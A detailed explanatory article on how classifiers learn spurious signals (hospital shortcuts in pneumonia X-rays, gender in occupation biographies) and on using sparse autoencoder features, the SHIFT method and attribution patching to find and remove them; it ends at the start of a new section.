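# Using sparse autoencoder features to list and test what a classifier has learned

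## Classifiers that give right answers for the wrong reason

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example chest X-rays into those with and without pneumonia. Developers usually collect examples, label each one with its correct class, and use a training algorithm to adjust the program's numerical weights until the outputs match the labels. The algorithm adjusts the weights only to match the labels, so if most of the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital, it may settle on a rule that recognises the hospital, since that rule matches the labels fairly well. The intended signal is the concept that the developers want the classifier to use. A spurious signal is a different concept that predicts the training labels but does not belong to the task.

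A classifier that relies on a spurious signal can pass every test on data like its training data and then fail on different data. To catch this beforehand, its developers need some way to see what the classifier has learned. One proposal uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the internal state of a larger one into many separate features. A person examines the features that influence the classifier's output and switches off those unrelated to the task.

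That internal state consists of activations. A neural network works in layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word) or one image patch. Activations hold far more information than any single task needs, so developers often build a classifier by training a probe on the activations of a large trained network whose weights stay fixed. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear. For an activation h, a linear probe with two classes computes a weighted sum w·h + c and picks the class by its sign.

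Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading without changing the network. On ResNet-50, an image network, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, which means the classes had become easier to separate with a linear rule. But a low error shows only that some linear rule fits the labels. It doesn't show which concept the rule picks out.

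### The hospital in the X-ray

The standard cautionary case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

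They trained an image network on the NIH and Mount Sinai data together and measured it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The network reached 0.931 on a pooled test of new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on the Indiana images. A model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone got 0.861 on the pooled test, so differences between hospitals could account for most of the network's performance there. Within a single hospital system, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

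A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of a typical image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The best evidence that disease prevalence caused the shortcut comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only how pneumonia cases were split between the two systems in the training data. When both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that test set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between the pooled and Indiana scores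 under unequal rates is too large to attribute to chance.

Within Mount Sinai, a network could separate emergency-department images from inpatient ones without error, and pneumonia rates differed between the two groups. The two departments' scanners came from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they went through the images by hand, and nobody would have put it on a list of biases to check. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a similar problem in later models, which lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from outside hospitals.

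### Nurses and professors

X-ray shortcuts are hard to study because nobody has a complete list of them, so researchers also use data in which they know the spurious signal and can control it. A common choice is the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, and professors are the largest group at 118,400. Each biography opens with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", which supplies the occupation label. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the text. The dataset also records a binary gender for each person, which De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred from the pronouns. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who fit neither category.

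Occupation classifiers pick up gender even when their training data was not contrived to teach it. One classifier in the study recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Deleting first names, pronouns and titles narrowed such gaps but did not close them. Even then, a network could correctly guess a person's gender 68.2% of the time on a sample balanced by gender and occupation, where chance is 50%. A developer who knows about the gender problem therefore cannot fix it just by deleting these words.

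In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on a worst-case version of this dataset, containing only male professors and female nurses. This training set is ambiguous because the intended signal (profession) and the spurious signal (gender) agree on every example. The classifier is a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and its input is the average activation over all the tokens of a biography.

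The training labels cannot determine how much such a probe relies on gender and how much on profession. Let g be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and let p be +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. Suppose the probe computes the score a·g + b·p and outputs "nurse" when the score is positive. Every training example has g = p, so its score is (a + b)·p. Training can fix only the sum a + b, because shifting weight between a and b leaves every training score unchanged.

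Here are three probes with a + b = 2, and their scores for all four kinds of people:

| Probe | a (gender) | b (profession) | Female nurse | Male professor | Male nurse | Female professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession only | 0 | 2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Gender only | 2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Mostly gender | 1.5 | 0.5 | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |

The three probes give identical scores on the training data. With the usual logistic conversion, each gives a female nurse an 88% probability of being a nurse. For a male nurse, the score is b − a, so the profession probe again gives 88%, but the gender probe gives 12% and classifies him as a professor.

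More biographies of the same kind would not help. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make the general point in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Functions whose expected error on the training distribution is below some small threshold all give nearly the same answers there, so held-out examples from that distribution cannot distinguish between them.

The weights that training reaches can depend on how strongly the activations encode each signal. Suppose they encode gender k times as strongly as profession, so that the probe receives the pair (k·g, p). Every training example is then (k, 1) or its negative, and plain gradient descent from zero weights can only move along that line. It ends with weights proportional to (k, 1), which makes a/b equal to k². At k = 2, gender supplies four fifths of the score on the training examples, and the probe classifies the male nurse as a professor. Real activations are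 noisier and have many more dimensions, but the toy case agrees with the tendency Lee and colleagues describe for standard training to favour whichever signal is most salient.

Exposing the difference requires a balanced set, meaning test data in which the two signals vary independently. Marks and colleagues use one with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The profession probe in the table classifies all of them correctly. The gender probe is right about every male professor and female nurse but wrong about every male nurse and female professor. Its overall accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as guessing, while its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever subgroup fares worst, is 0%.

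Such failures are even harder to see in average accuracy when the misclassified group is rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a bird-recognition dataset called Waterbirds, in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test data but reached only 60.0% on the worst group.

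### Remedies that need someone to know the answer

Machine learning has many methods for dealing with spurious signals. Most of them need disambiguating labels, meaning labels on examples where the intended and spurious signals disagree.

Sagawa and colleagues used a form of reweighting. They split the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute, and trained the network to reduce the error of the worst-performing group. With early stopping, this brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. The method requires a group label on every training example, so someone must already have thought of the attribute. It also requires every group to contain examples. The ambiguous set has no male nurses, so giving that group more weight would have no effect.

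Some variants guess the groups. Just Train Twice, for instance, trains a second model to concentrate on the examples a first model got wrong. But on the ambiguous set, a model that relies on gender makes no mistakes that would reveal this. These variants also use group information for tuning. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that Just Train Twice reaches 86.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group without group labels in the training data, but the validation data used to tune it had them.

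A remedy that takes less compute is to retrain only the last layer, on a small set with all groups equally represented. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this matched or beat more elaborate methods. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird type agreed on every image, much like the ambiguous set, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94% with no retraining. They explained that the network already represented the birds well but put too much weight on the background.

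That is encouraging for repairing classifiers by removing the spurious signal, but it does not always hold. The network had already learned from a large general image collection before it saw any Waterbirds. In a separate experiment, the intended signal, a photograph of a car or truck, was much harder to recover when it was perfectly correlated with a simple handwritten digit. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The method also requires a balanced retraining set, which the ambiguous case lacks.

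The concept erasure method in *LEACE* (2023) edits activations as little as possible while making their covariance with a chosen concept zero. After the edit, no linear classifier can use the concept, a property that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) and other work call linear guardedness. Erasure doesn't require nurse-or-professor labels on male nurses, but it does require examples labelled for a named concept. Those examples must come from outside the ambiguous set, because the gender and profession labels in that set are identical and erasing one concept would also erase the other.

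Marks and colleagues argue that some tasks rule out disambiguating labels, for example when each class comes from its own data source. They add that a signal is objectionable because nobody intended it, however well it predicts the labels. Both points seem right, but disambiguating labels can still help where they exist. Lee and colleagues train several classifiers that agree on the labelled data but disagree on a broader set of unlabelled data, then ask a person to label the disputed examples. If the labelled pictures always show cows on grass and camels on sand, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background. In their experiments, a single label was sometimes enough. A developer who can find and label one example of a male nurse should probably do that before trying anything more elaborate. The problem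 is harder when no such example is available or nobody knows what kind to look for.

### Reading the concepts inside the classifier

In those cases, a person can instead list the concepts in the classifier's activations, find the ones that affect its output, review them, and reject those that are not part of the task. Marks and colleagues call their version of this method SHIFT. The reviewer needs no examples of male nurses and does not have to suspect gender in advance, provided that gender appears on the list in a recognisable form. Lee and colleagues had suggested something similar for images, where a person compares the regions that each candidate classifier relies on, but their version still needs unlabelled images on which the candidates disagree.

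Each label on such a list is a hypothesis. Suppose a feature is strongly active on "she" and "her", and a reader labels it "female pronouns". If the label is right, the feature should also be active on female pronouns in text the reader has not seen, and inactive on mentions of ward rounds and patient care. If it is just as active on hospital vocabulary in biographies of men, the label is wrong, and removing the feature would damage the signal the classifier is meant to use.

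Whether the classifier uses the feature is a separate question, and answering it requires an intervention. One can swap only the pronouns in a biography and see whether the output changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar test on their own occupation classifiers, removing first names and swapping the other gendered words. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the type of classifier. One can also ablate the feature by setting it to zero or to its average while the model runs. If the hypothesis is correct, ablation should make the output less sensitive to the swap. If ablation does not change the output at all, the feature may be a good detector of female pronouns that this classifier does not use.

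The balanced set tests the procedure as a whole. If the rejected features carried the spurious signal and the intended signal is still intact, removing those features should raise accuracy on male nurses and female professors. A developer in the field would usually have no such set, but in research, Marks and colleagues can keep its labels out of the procedure and use them afterwards for scoring.

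None of these tests can show that gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. The person reading the list of features has to decide that, because it depends on how the task is defined.

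## How a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts

The simplest list to read would be a list of neurons, which are the individual coordinates of an activation vector. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 coordinates, so for each one a person could collect the texts on which it is high and look for a common theme. Often the texts have no obvious theme. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If a classifier relied on a polysemantic neuron, a person could not tell which of its meanings mattered, or switch off one and keep the other.

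### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons because each concept has its own direction in the activation space and these directions may overlap slightly. A 512-dimensional space can contain at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it can contain vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in this space typically has an absolute value of about 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

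*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of two neurons representing five concepts. "Dog" might be 0.5 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, while "apple" is 1 and 0.5. This occasionally causes confusion, because "dog" and "heart" together may produce values that look like "apple".

The confusion grows with the number of concepts active at once. Suppose concepts have random directions in 512 dimensions and each active concept has strength 1. Measuring the activation along the direction of an absent concept should give 0. With 20 other concepts active, the reading is typically off by about √(20/512), or 0.2, and with 200 active it is off by about 0.6. Superposition is therefore practical only if most concepts are absent from most inputs, which is plausible for something like nursing vocabulary. This fits experiments on toy networks, where, according to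 *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the most common and important concepts get their own dimensions and rarer ones share dimensions. How far that result carries over to full-size language models was still an open question.

If the hypothesis is right, the concepts are present in the activations, but nobody knows in which directions.

### Taking an activation apart

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions without labels, by learning to rebuild activations from a few parts at a time. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature:

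f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here b is a learned offset, W has one row of weights per feature, and c holds one bias per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either silent or positive. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction v_i, adds up the results and puts the offset back. The reconstruction error ε(x) is whatever the sum misses, so the full decomposition is exact:

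x = f_1(x)·v_1 + f_2(x)·v_2 + … + b + ε(x)

In a two-dimensional example, the dictionary has three features, one more than the number of dimensions, and each row of W equals its feature's direction. The offset b is (1, 1), every bias is −0.1, and the activation to decompose is x = (−0.7, 3.6). Subtracting b from x gives (−1.7, 2.6).

| Feature | Direction | Direction · (x − b) | With bias | After ReLU |
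|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | (1, 0) | −1.70 | −1.80 | 0 |
| Nursing vocabulary | (−0.6, 0.8) | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| University vocabulary | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.06 | −1.16 | 0 |

Only the nursing feature is active. The decoder computes (1, 1) + 3·(−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 3.4), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.2). A person would add the names in the first column after looking at the texts on which each feature is active, since the names are not part of the autoencoder.

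The same dictionary does worse when two concepts occur together. If female pronouns and nursing vocabulary are both present at strength 2, then x − b is 2·(1, 0) + 2·(−0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 1.6). The two directions point partly against each other, so each concept cancels some of the other, and the encoder gives each a strength of only 0.7. Both correct features appear on the list, but the reconstruction error is about 65% as long as x − b. Three directions in a plane cannot avoid this interference, but a layer with 512 dimensions has much more room to keep directions from interfering.

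Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make a loss as small as possible over a very large number of activations. The loss has two terms, the squared length of the error and a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f_1 + f_2 + …)

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes activity. With λ = 0.1, the first input above has a loss of 0.05 + 0.1·3 = 0.35. Marks and colleagues also use λ = 0.1, but their formula uses the length of the error instead of the squared length.

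The decoder's directions must have length 1. Otherwise, training could nearly eliminate the penalty by dividing every strength by a thousand and making every direction a thousand times longer, which would leave the reconstruction the same.

Even with that constraint, the penalty distorts the strengths. If the ideal strength of a lone feature is 3, the loss is (3 − f)² + 0.1·f, which is smallest at f = 2.95. In general, the penalty lowers such a feature by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its ideal strength was below λ/2. Raising λ therefore leaves fewer features active for each token, but it also increases the error and loses faint concepts.

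### The dictionaries for Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders on Pythia-70M, one for each place in the model where they wanted to read concepts. One covers the embeddings, the vectors that stand for the tokens before the first layer. Each of the six layers has three more: one for the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; one for the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and one for the residual stream, the running total to which attention and the MLP add their results. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, 64 times the number of dimensions in the activation, for a total of about 620,000.

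Marks and colleagues trained on the first 128 tokens of random documents from The Pile, a large and varied collection of English text. Training ran for 120,000 steps of 16,384 tokens, or about 2 billion tokens. Some features stop being active during training and so never improve. Every 25,000 steps, the researchers reset any feature that had been inactive for the previous 12,500.

| Dictionaries | Features active per token | Variance unexplained | Features active at least once in the test batch |
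|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 3 | 4% | 36% |
| Attention outputs | 127–215 | 8–17% | 12–20% |
| MLP outputs | 5–160 | 1–15% | 25–44% |
| Residual stream | 54–108 | 4–15% | 22–45% |

Marks and colleagues summarise the unexplained variance as 1–15%, although it is 17% in one attention layer. The attention dictionaries are also the least sparse. With 215 features active on an average token, the autoencoder describes a vector of 512 numbers with 215 others. A person could hardly read all the active features for even one sentence of text.

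The last column is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues give the size of the test batch as 512 tokens, but that cannot be right. At about 3 active features per token, 512 tokens could activate at most some 1,800 different features of the embedding dictionary, yet the reported 36% is nearly 11,800 features. The batch was probably 512 longer passages. Either way, a feature that did not activate is not necessarily useless, since it may represent something the batch did not contain.

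Even a small share of unexplained variance can affect the model's predictions. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction, the model's next-token loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58. A rise of 0.58 reduces the probability of the correct token, on a geometric average, to a little over half of what it was. They also report that the reconstructions recover 92–97% of the loss, but that figure is relative to setting the whole residual stream at that layer to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. In their experiments, they add the reconstruction error back while the model runs. This leaves the classifier's output unchanged, but a concept that exists only in the error doesn't appear on the list.

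Training the autoencoder on the general text in The Pile may allow it to separate female pronouns from nursing vocabulary without labels for either. In the ambiguous set of nurse and professor biographies, the two always occur together. An autoencoder trained only on those biographies could represent both with one direction, and the sparsity penalty would be lower for one direction than for two. In general text, "she" mostly appears in passages unrelated to nursing, so a combined direction would reconstruct those passages badly.

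### How coarse or fine the list is

The dictionary's size affects how finely the list divides a subject. Suppose that, after subtracting the offset, texts about nursing have the activation (4, 3) and texts about surgery have (4, −3). A dictionary with one feature would get the lowest squared error with the direction (1, 0), which a reader might label "medicine". It reconstructs both as (4, 0), with a squared error of 9 for each.

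With room for two features, training can use (0.8, 0.6) for nursing and (0.8, −0.6) for surgery. Each reconstructs its own texts perfectly at strength 5, but the list no longer has an entry for medicine in general. Adding a third feature would not necessarily restore it. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) could use the first for medicine and the other two for the difference between the specialties, and it would also reconstruct every text perfectly. But each text would then need one feature at strength 4 and another at strength 3, and training penalises that total of 7 more than the 5 of a single specialised feature. When a general feature breaks up into specific ones in this way, researchers call it feature splitting.

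A dictionary that is too coarse or too fine can make a classifier harder to check. A coarse dictionary may have a single feature for women in caring professions, and ablating it would remove part of the intended signal along with the spurious one. With a fine dictionary, the person checking may have to find and reject separate features for "she", for "her" and for several groups of women's first names.

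Marks and colleagues used the plain ReLU encoder described above. Three later designs change how the autoencoder selects active features or organises the dictionary.

A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 2 the outputs 3.0, 0.4 and 0.3 become 3.0, 0.4 and 0. The developer can therefore choose the number of active features directly, without trying out values of λ. There is also no sparsity penalty to reduce the strengths of the features that remain. Its weakness is that a comma gets as many features as a technical term. BatchTopK reduces this problem by applying the limit across a batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more features than others.

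JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and sets outputs below it to 0, leaving higher outputs unchanged. An ordinary ReLU can remove weak outputs only with a negative bias, which lowers the strong ones by the same amount. For example, removing an output of 0.4 takes a bias of −0.4, which also reduces an output of 3.0 to 2.6. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 turns the 0.4 into 0 and keeps the 3.0. The usual penalty for this design counts the active features, regardless of their strength. Because a count changes in jumps, it has no useful slope for training, so developers use an approximate slope near the threshold.

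Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the order of the dictionary. The loss includes the reconstruction error for the first few features alone, then for a larger group that contains them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In the medical example, suppose the first group contains only one feature. If that feature is "medicine", it leaves a squared error of 9 on both kinds of text. If it is the nursing direction, active only on nursing texts, it leaves 0 on those and 25 on texts about surgery, an average of 12.5. Keeping "medicine" therefore lowers the error by 3.5, which far outweighs the extra sparsity penalty of 0.2 at λ = 0.1. As a result, the general feature stays in the dictionary, near the front, and the specific ones come later. A reader could start with the broad entries and look at the finer ones only where necessary.

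### Features or neurons

Training a sparse autoencoder is worthwhile here only if people can interpret its features more easily than neurons. Marks and colleagues tested this with volunteers from a Slack channel for machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each feature or neuron, the raters saw the tokens on which it was most active, some passages containing those tokens, and the tokens whose probability changed most when it was ablated. They then wrote a description of the feature or neuron and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

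Raters gave random features an average interpretability score of 52.8, compared with 32.6 for random neurons. The gap was wider among the 30 of each kind with the largest estimated effect on the biography classifier, where features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0. This comparison matters more for SHIFT, because a person using it reads only the features that influence the classifier. The average of 52.8 for random features suggests that not all of the dictionary is clear. The raters were also specialists, and they often described the subject of the passages but missed a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns. The scores measure how easy raters found a feature to interpret, so a feature can score high even if the rater misinterpreted it.

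Features also gave shorter explanations than neurons did. When Pythia-70M had to choose a verb form to match its subject, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of its performance, while explaining half of its performance with neurons took around 1,500. This comparison somewhat favors features, because each error term is an entire vector containing whatever the dictionary missed. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an error term can't be fairly compared with a neuron.

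In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the reason for building dictionaries in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as a working hypothesis. He argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by a cat's face and the front of a car. When he retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and data but later improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Versions with less capacity learned coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that unrelated concepts would share a neuron.

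For language models, his main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model several hundred times larger than Pythia-70M. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative can count as two poles with one main function each.

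Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single meaning. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one meaning or several. He explains many such cases by how a neuron's meaning grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. The progression makes sense once someone has traced it, but someone who saw only the final examples might well mislabel the neuron.

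These percentages can change a lot with the measuring method. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The network has not changed, so the whole increase comes from better tools and different criteria. Architecture also matters: *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes how replacing one mathematical function inside the MLP let a person quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons instead of 35%, though it may also have hidden other concepts more deeply.

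Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. A neuron with a harmless label might play a quite different role in combination with other neurons. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he also thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The objection about completeness seems right, but it applies to sparse autoencoders too, since their dictionaries leave part of every activation unexplained and many of their features are hard to interpret.

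Two follow-ups appeared in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, concludes that MLP neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

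A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is a problem for anyone who wants to edit a classifier. Shone and Dunlap examined one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name John both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is clear on any single input, but ablation applies to every input, so removing the neuron because of the password cracker would also affect what the model says about the Gospel's author. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons have some connection to the fact. If gender is spread across neurons in the same way, a list of neurons could take a lot of work to use even if each entry is easy to understand.

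The low ratings in Marks and colleagues do not refute Cammarata, partly because the two sides use "neuron" differently. Marks and colleagues count any coordinate of an activation, including those of the residual stream and the attention outputs, where little in the network's design gives a single coordinate its own meaning. Tigges and colleagues study the MLP's hidden units, each of which has its own activation, in much larger models. Those neurons have advantages for checking a classifier because they need no second network and leave no reconstruction error. For Pythia-70M, the evidence still favours features, and Marks and colleagues gave up on a neuron version of SHIFT because they could interpret almost none of the neurons involved. For a model the size of Qwen3-32B, the most useful comparison would be to give people a feature list and a neuron list for the same biased classifier and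 see which list leads to edits that do better on a balanced set.

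## Finding which features the classifier uses

Of the roughly 620,000 features in the Pythia-70M dictionaries, a person needs to read only those that the biography classifier uses. A feature can be active or correlate with the label without the classifier using it. A feature for commas is active on almost every biography but probably has nothing to do with the classifier's answer. Every nurse in the ambiguous set is a woman, so a feature for female pronouns correlates with the label "nurse" whether or not the classifier uses it.

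The gender-only and profession-only probes from the first section show the difference between a feature that correlates with the label and one the classifier uses. Both probes give a female nurse a score of +2, and the gender signal has the same correlation with the label in both cases. Setting the gender signal to zero lowers the gender probe's score to 0 but leaves the profession probe's score at +2. Only this kind of change in the output supports the claim that a classifier uses a feature.

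### The effect of removing a feature

Marks and colleagues measure the change with the indirect effect. They take the output on an input x, set one feature's strength f_i to zero, recompute everything after it, and subtract:

IE = m(x with f_i = 0) − m(x)

Here m can be any number computed from the output. For a classifier, they suggest m = −log C(y|x), where C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives the correct label y. Then m is 0 when that probability is 100%, 0.13 when it is 88%, and 0.69 when it is 50%.

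Because m grows as the classifier gets worse, a positive indirect effect means the feature was helping, and a negative one means it was pushing towards the wrong label, as nursing vocabulary might in the biography of a professor of medicine. The sign does not distinguish the intended signal from the spurious one. On the ambiguous set, female pronouns help the classifier recognise every nurse, so a feature for them gets a positive effect, just as a feature for nursing vocabulary does.

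A feature's strength can also be replaced with a value other than zero. In their grammar experiments, Marks and colleagues compare pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and replace a feature's strength on one input with its strength on the other. A biography has no natural partner, so they use zero. Using zero can give a large effect to a feature that has the same strength on every biography, even though such a feature cannot help tell nurses from professors. Setting the feature to its average would give it an effect of zero.

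### When the classifier reads the feature's own layer

The biography probe reads the residual stream after the fifth of Pythia-70M's six layers, averaged over tokens. For features in that layer's dictionary, simple algebra gives the exact effect on the score. The probe computes w·h̄ + c, where h̄ is the average activation. The autoencoder splits each token's activation into features, an offset b and an error ε, and averaging over tokens preserves the split:

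w·h̄ + c = f̄_1·(w·v_1) + f̄_2·(w·v_2) + … + w·b + w·ε̄ + c

Here f̄_i is the feature's mean strength over the tokens, and v_i is its direction. Setting feature i to zero on every token deletes one term. If the error keeps its original value, nothing else changes, so

change in score = −f̄_i·(w·v_i)

A feature therefore matters to the score only if it is present in the text and its direction also lines up with the probe's weights. Suppose the biography of a female nurse has a score of 2, where positive scores mean "nurse":

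| Feature | Mean strength | w·v_i | Score after ablation | Probability of "nurse" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | 0.4 | 3 | 0.80 | 69% | 0.244 |
| Nursing vocabulary | 0.6 | 1 | 1.40 | 80% | 0.093 |
| Commas | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 88% | 0.005 |
| University vocabulary | 0 | −2 | 2.00 | 88% | 0 |

Ranking the features by mean strength would put commas first. If they were ranked by the size of w·v_i, university vocabulary would come second, even though this biography contains none and removing that feature therefore changes nothing.

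Changes in the score add exactly, so removing the pronoun and nursing features together lowers the score by 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. Because m is a nonlinear function of the score, indirect effects on m do not add. The joint effect here is 0.471, while the two separate effects sum to 0.338.

### Features in earlier layers

A feature in an earlier layer affects the probe through attention and MLPs, so no fixed vector w describes its influence. Rerunning the model with that feature set to zero would still measure its exact effect, but each feature would need its own run. Based on the figures Marks and colleagues give for their dictionaries, about 1,500 features in the layers up to the probe are active on an average token, and a whole biography activates more.

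Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It measures how steeply m changes as the feature's strength changes, then assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero:

estimated IE = −f_i·(g·v_i)

Here g is the gradient of m, the list of its slopes with respect to each coordinate of the activation. It takes the place of the earlier w, but varies across biographies and tokens. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes g at every layer and token. One forward and one backward pass can therefore score every feature. Taking the replacement values from a second input requires a second forward pass.

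The reconstruction error is the activation minus the reconstruction. If the program treats this error as a function of the features, an opposite change in the error cancels any change a feature makes to the reconstruction, so every feature gets a slope of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant.

A straight-line estimate can be far too low when the classifier is confident. At a score of 2, m falls at a rate of 0.119 per unit increase in score. The female-pronoun feature contributes 1.2 to the score, so attribution patching estimates its effect as 0.143. The true effect is 0.244 because m becomes steeper as the score drops. The error grows at higher scores. If the score is 6 and one feature contributes 5 of it, the estimate is 0.012 and the true effect is 0.311.

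Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between the original strength and zero. Marks and colleagues use ten points, which gives 0.256 in the pronoun example. Their printed formula adds the ten slopes without dividing by ten. Omitting the division would not change the ranking, but it would make every score ten times too large, which matters when reusing their cut-off.

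The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. The method can handle all the features at one place in the model together, but not two features when one feeds into the other, so it must repeat the ten steps for each successive stage. The embeddings and two stages for each of five layers make eleven stages, so one biography takes about 110 forward and backward passes. This is practical for a model as small as Pythia-70M.

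To check both methods, Marks and colleagues computed exact effects on 30 sentences from one of their grammar tasks. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and in the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much closer to the exact effects there, so they used it for their experiments. They also found that early components typically handle specific tokens. Attribution patching might therefore underestimate the effect of an easily recognised feature, such as one that detects the word "she".

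In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to the layers after the altered component. This fits this pattern, since an early feature has more layers after it. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion to account for how the slope changes as the component is altered. In the pronoun example, this raises the estimate from 0.143 to 0.219. The size of the added term relative to the original estimate, 0.53 here, also helps identify unreliable estimates. When it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and the sign may be wrong.

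They propose scoring every component with attribution patching and correcting only those with a high warning value. The correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. They estimate that integrated gradients takes around 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion or more parameters. A five-step version of their correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Their experiments cover attention heads and neurons, and do not establish how much extra error a sparse autoencoder's encoder would add.

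### Rankings made without an intervention

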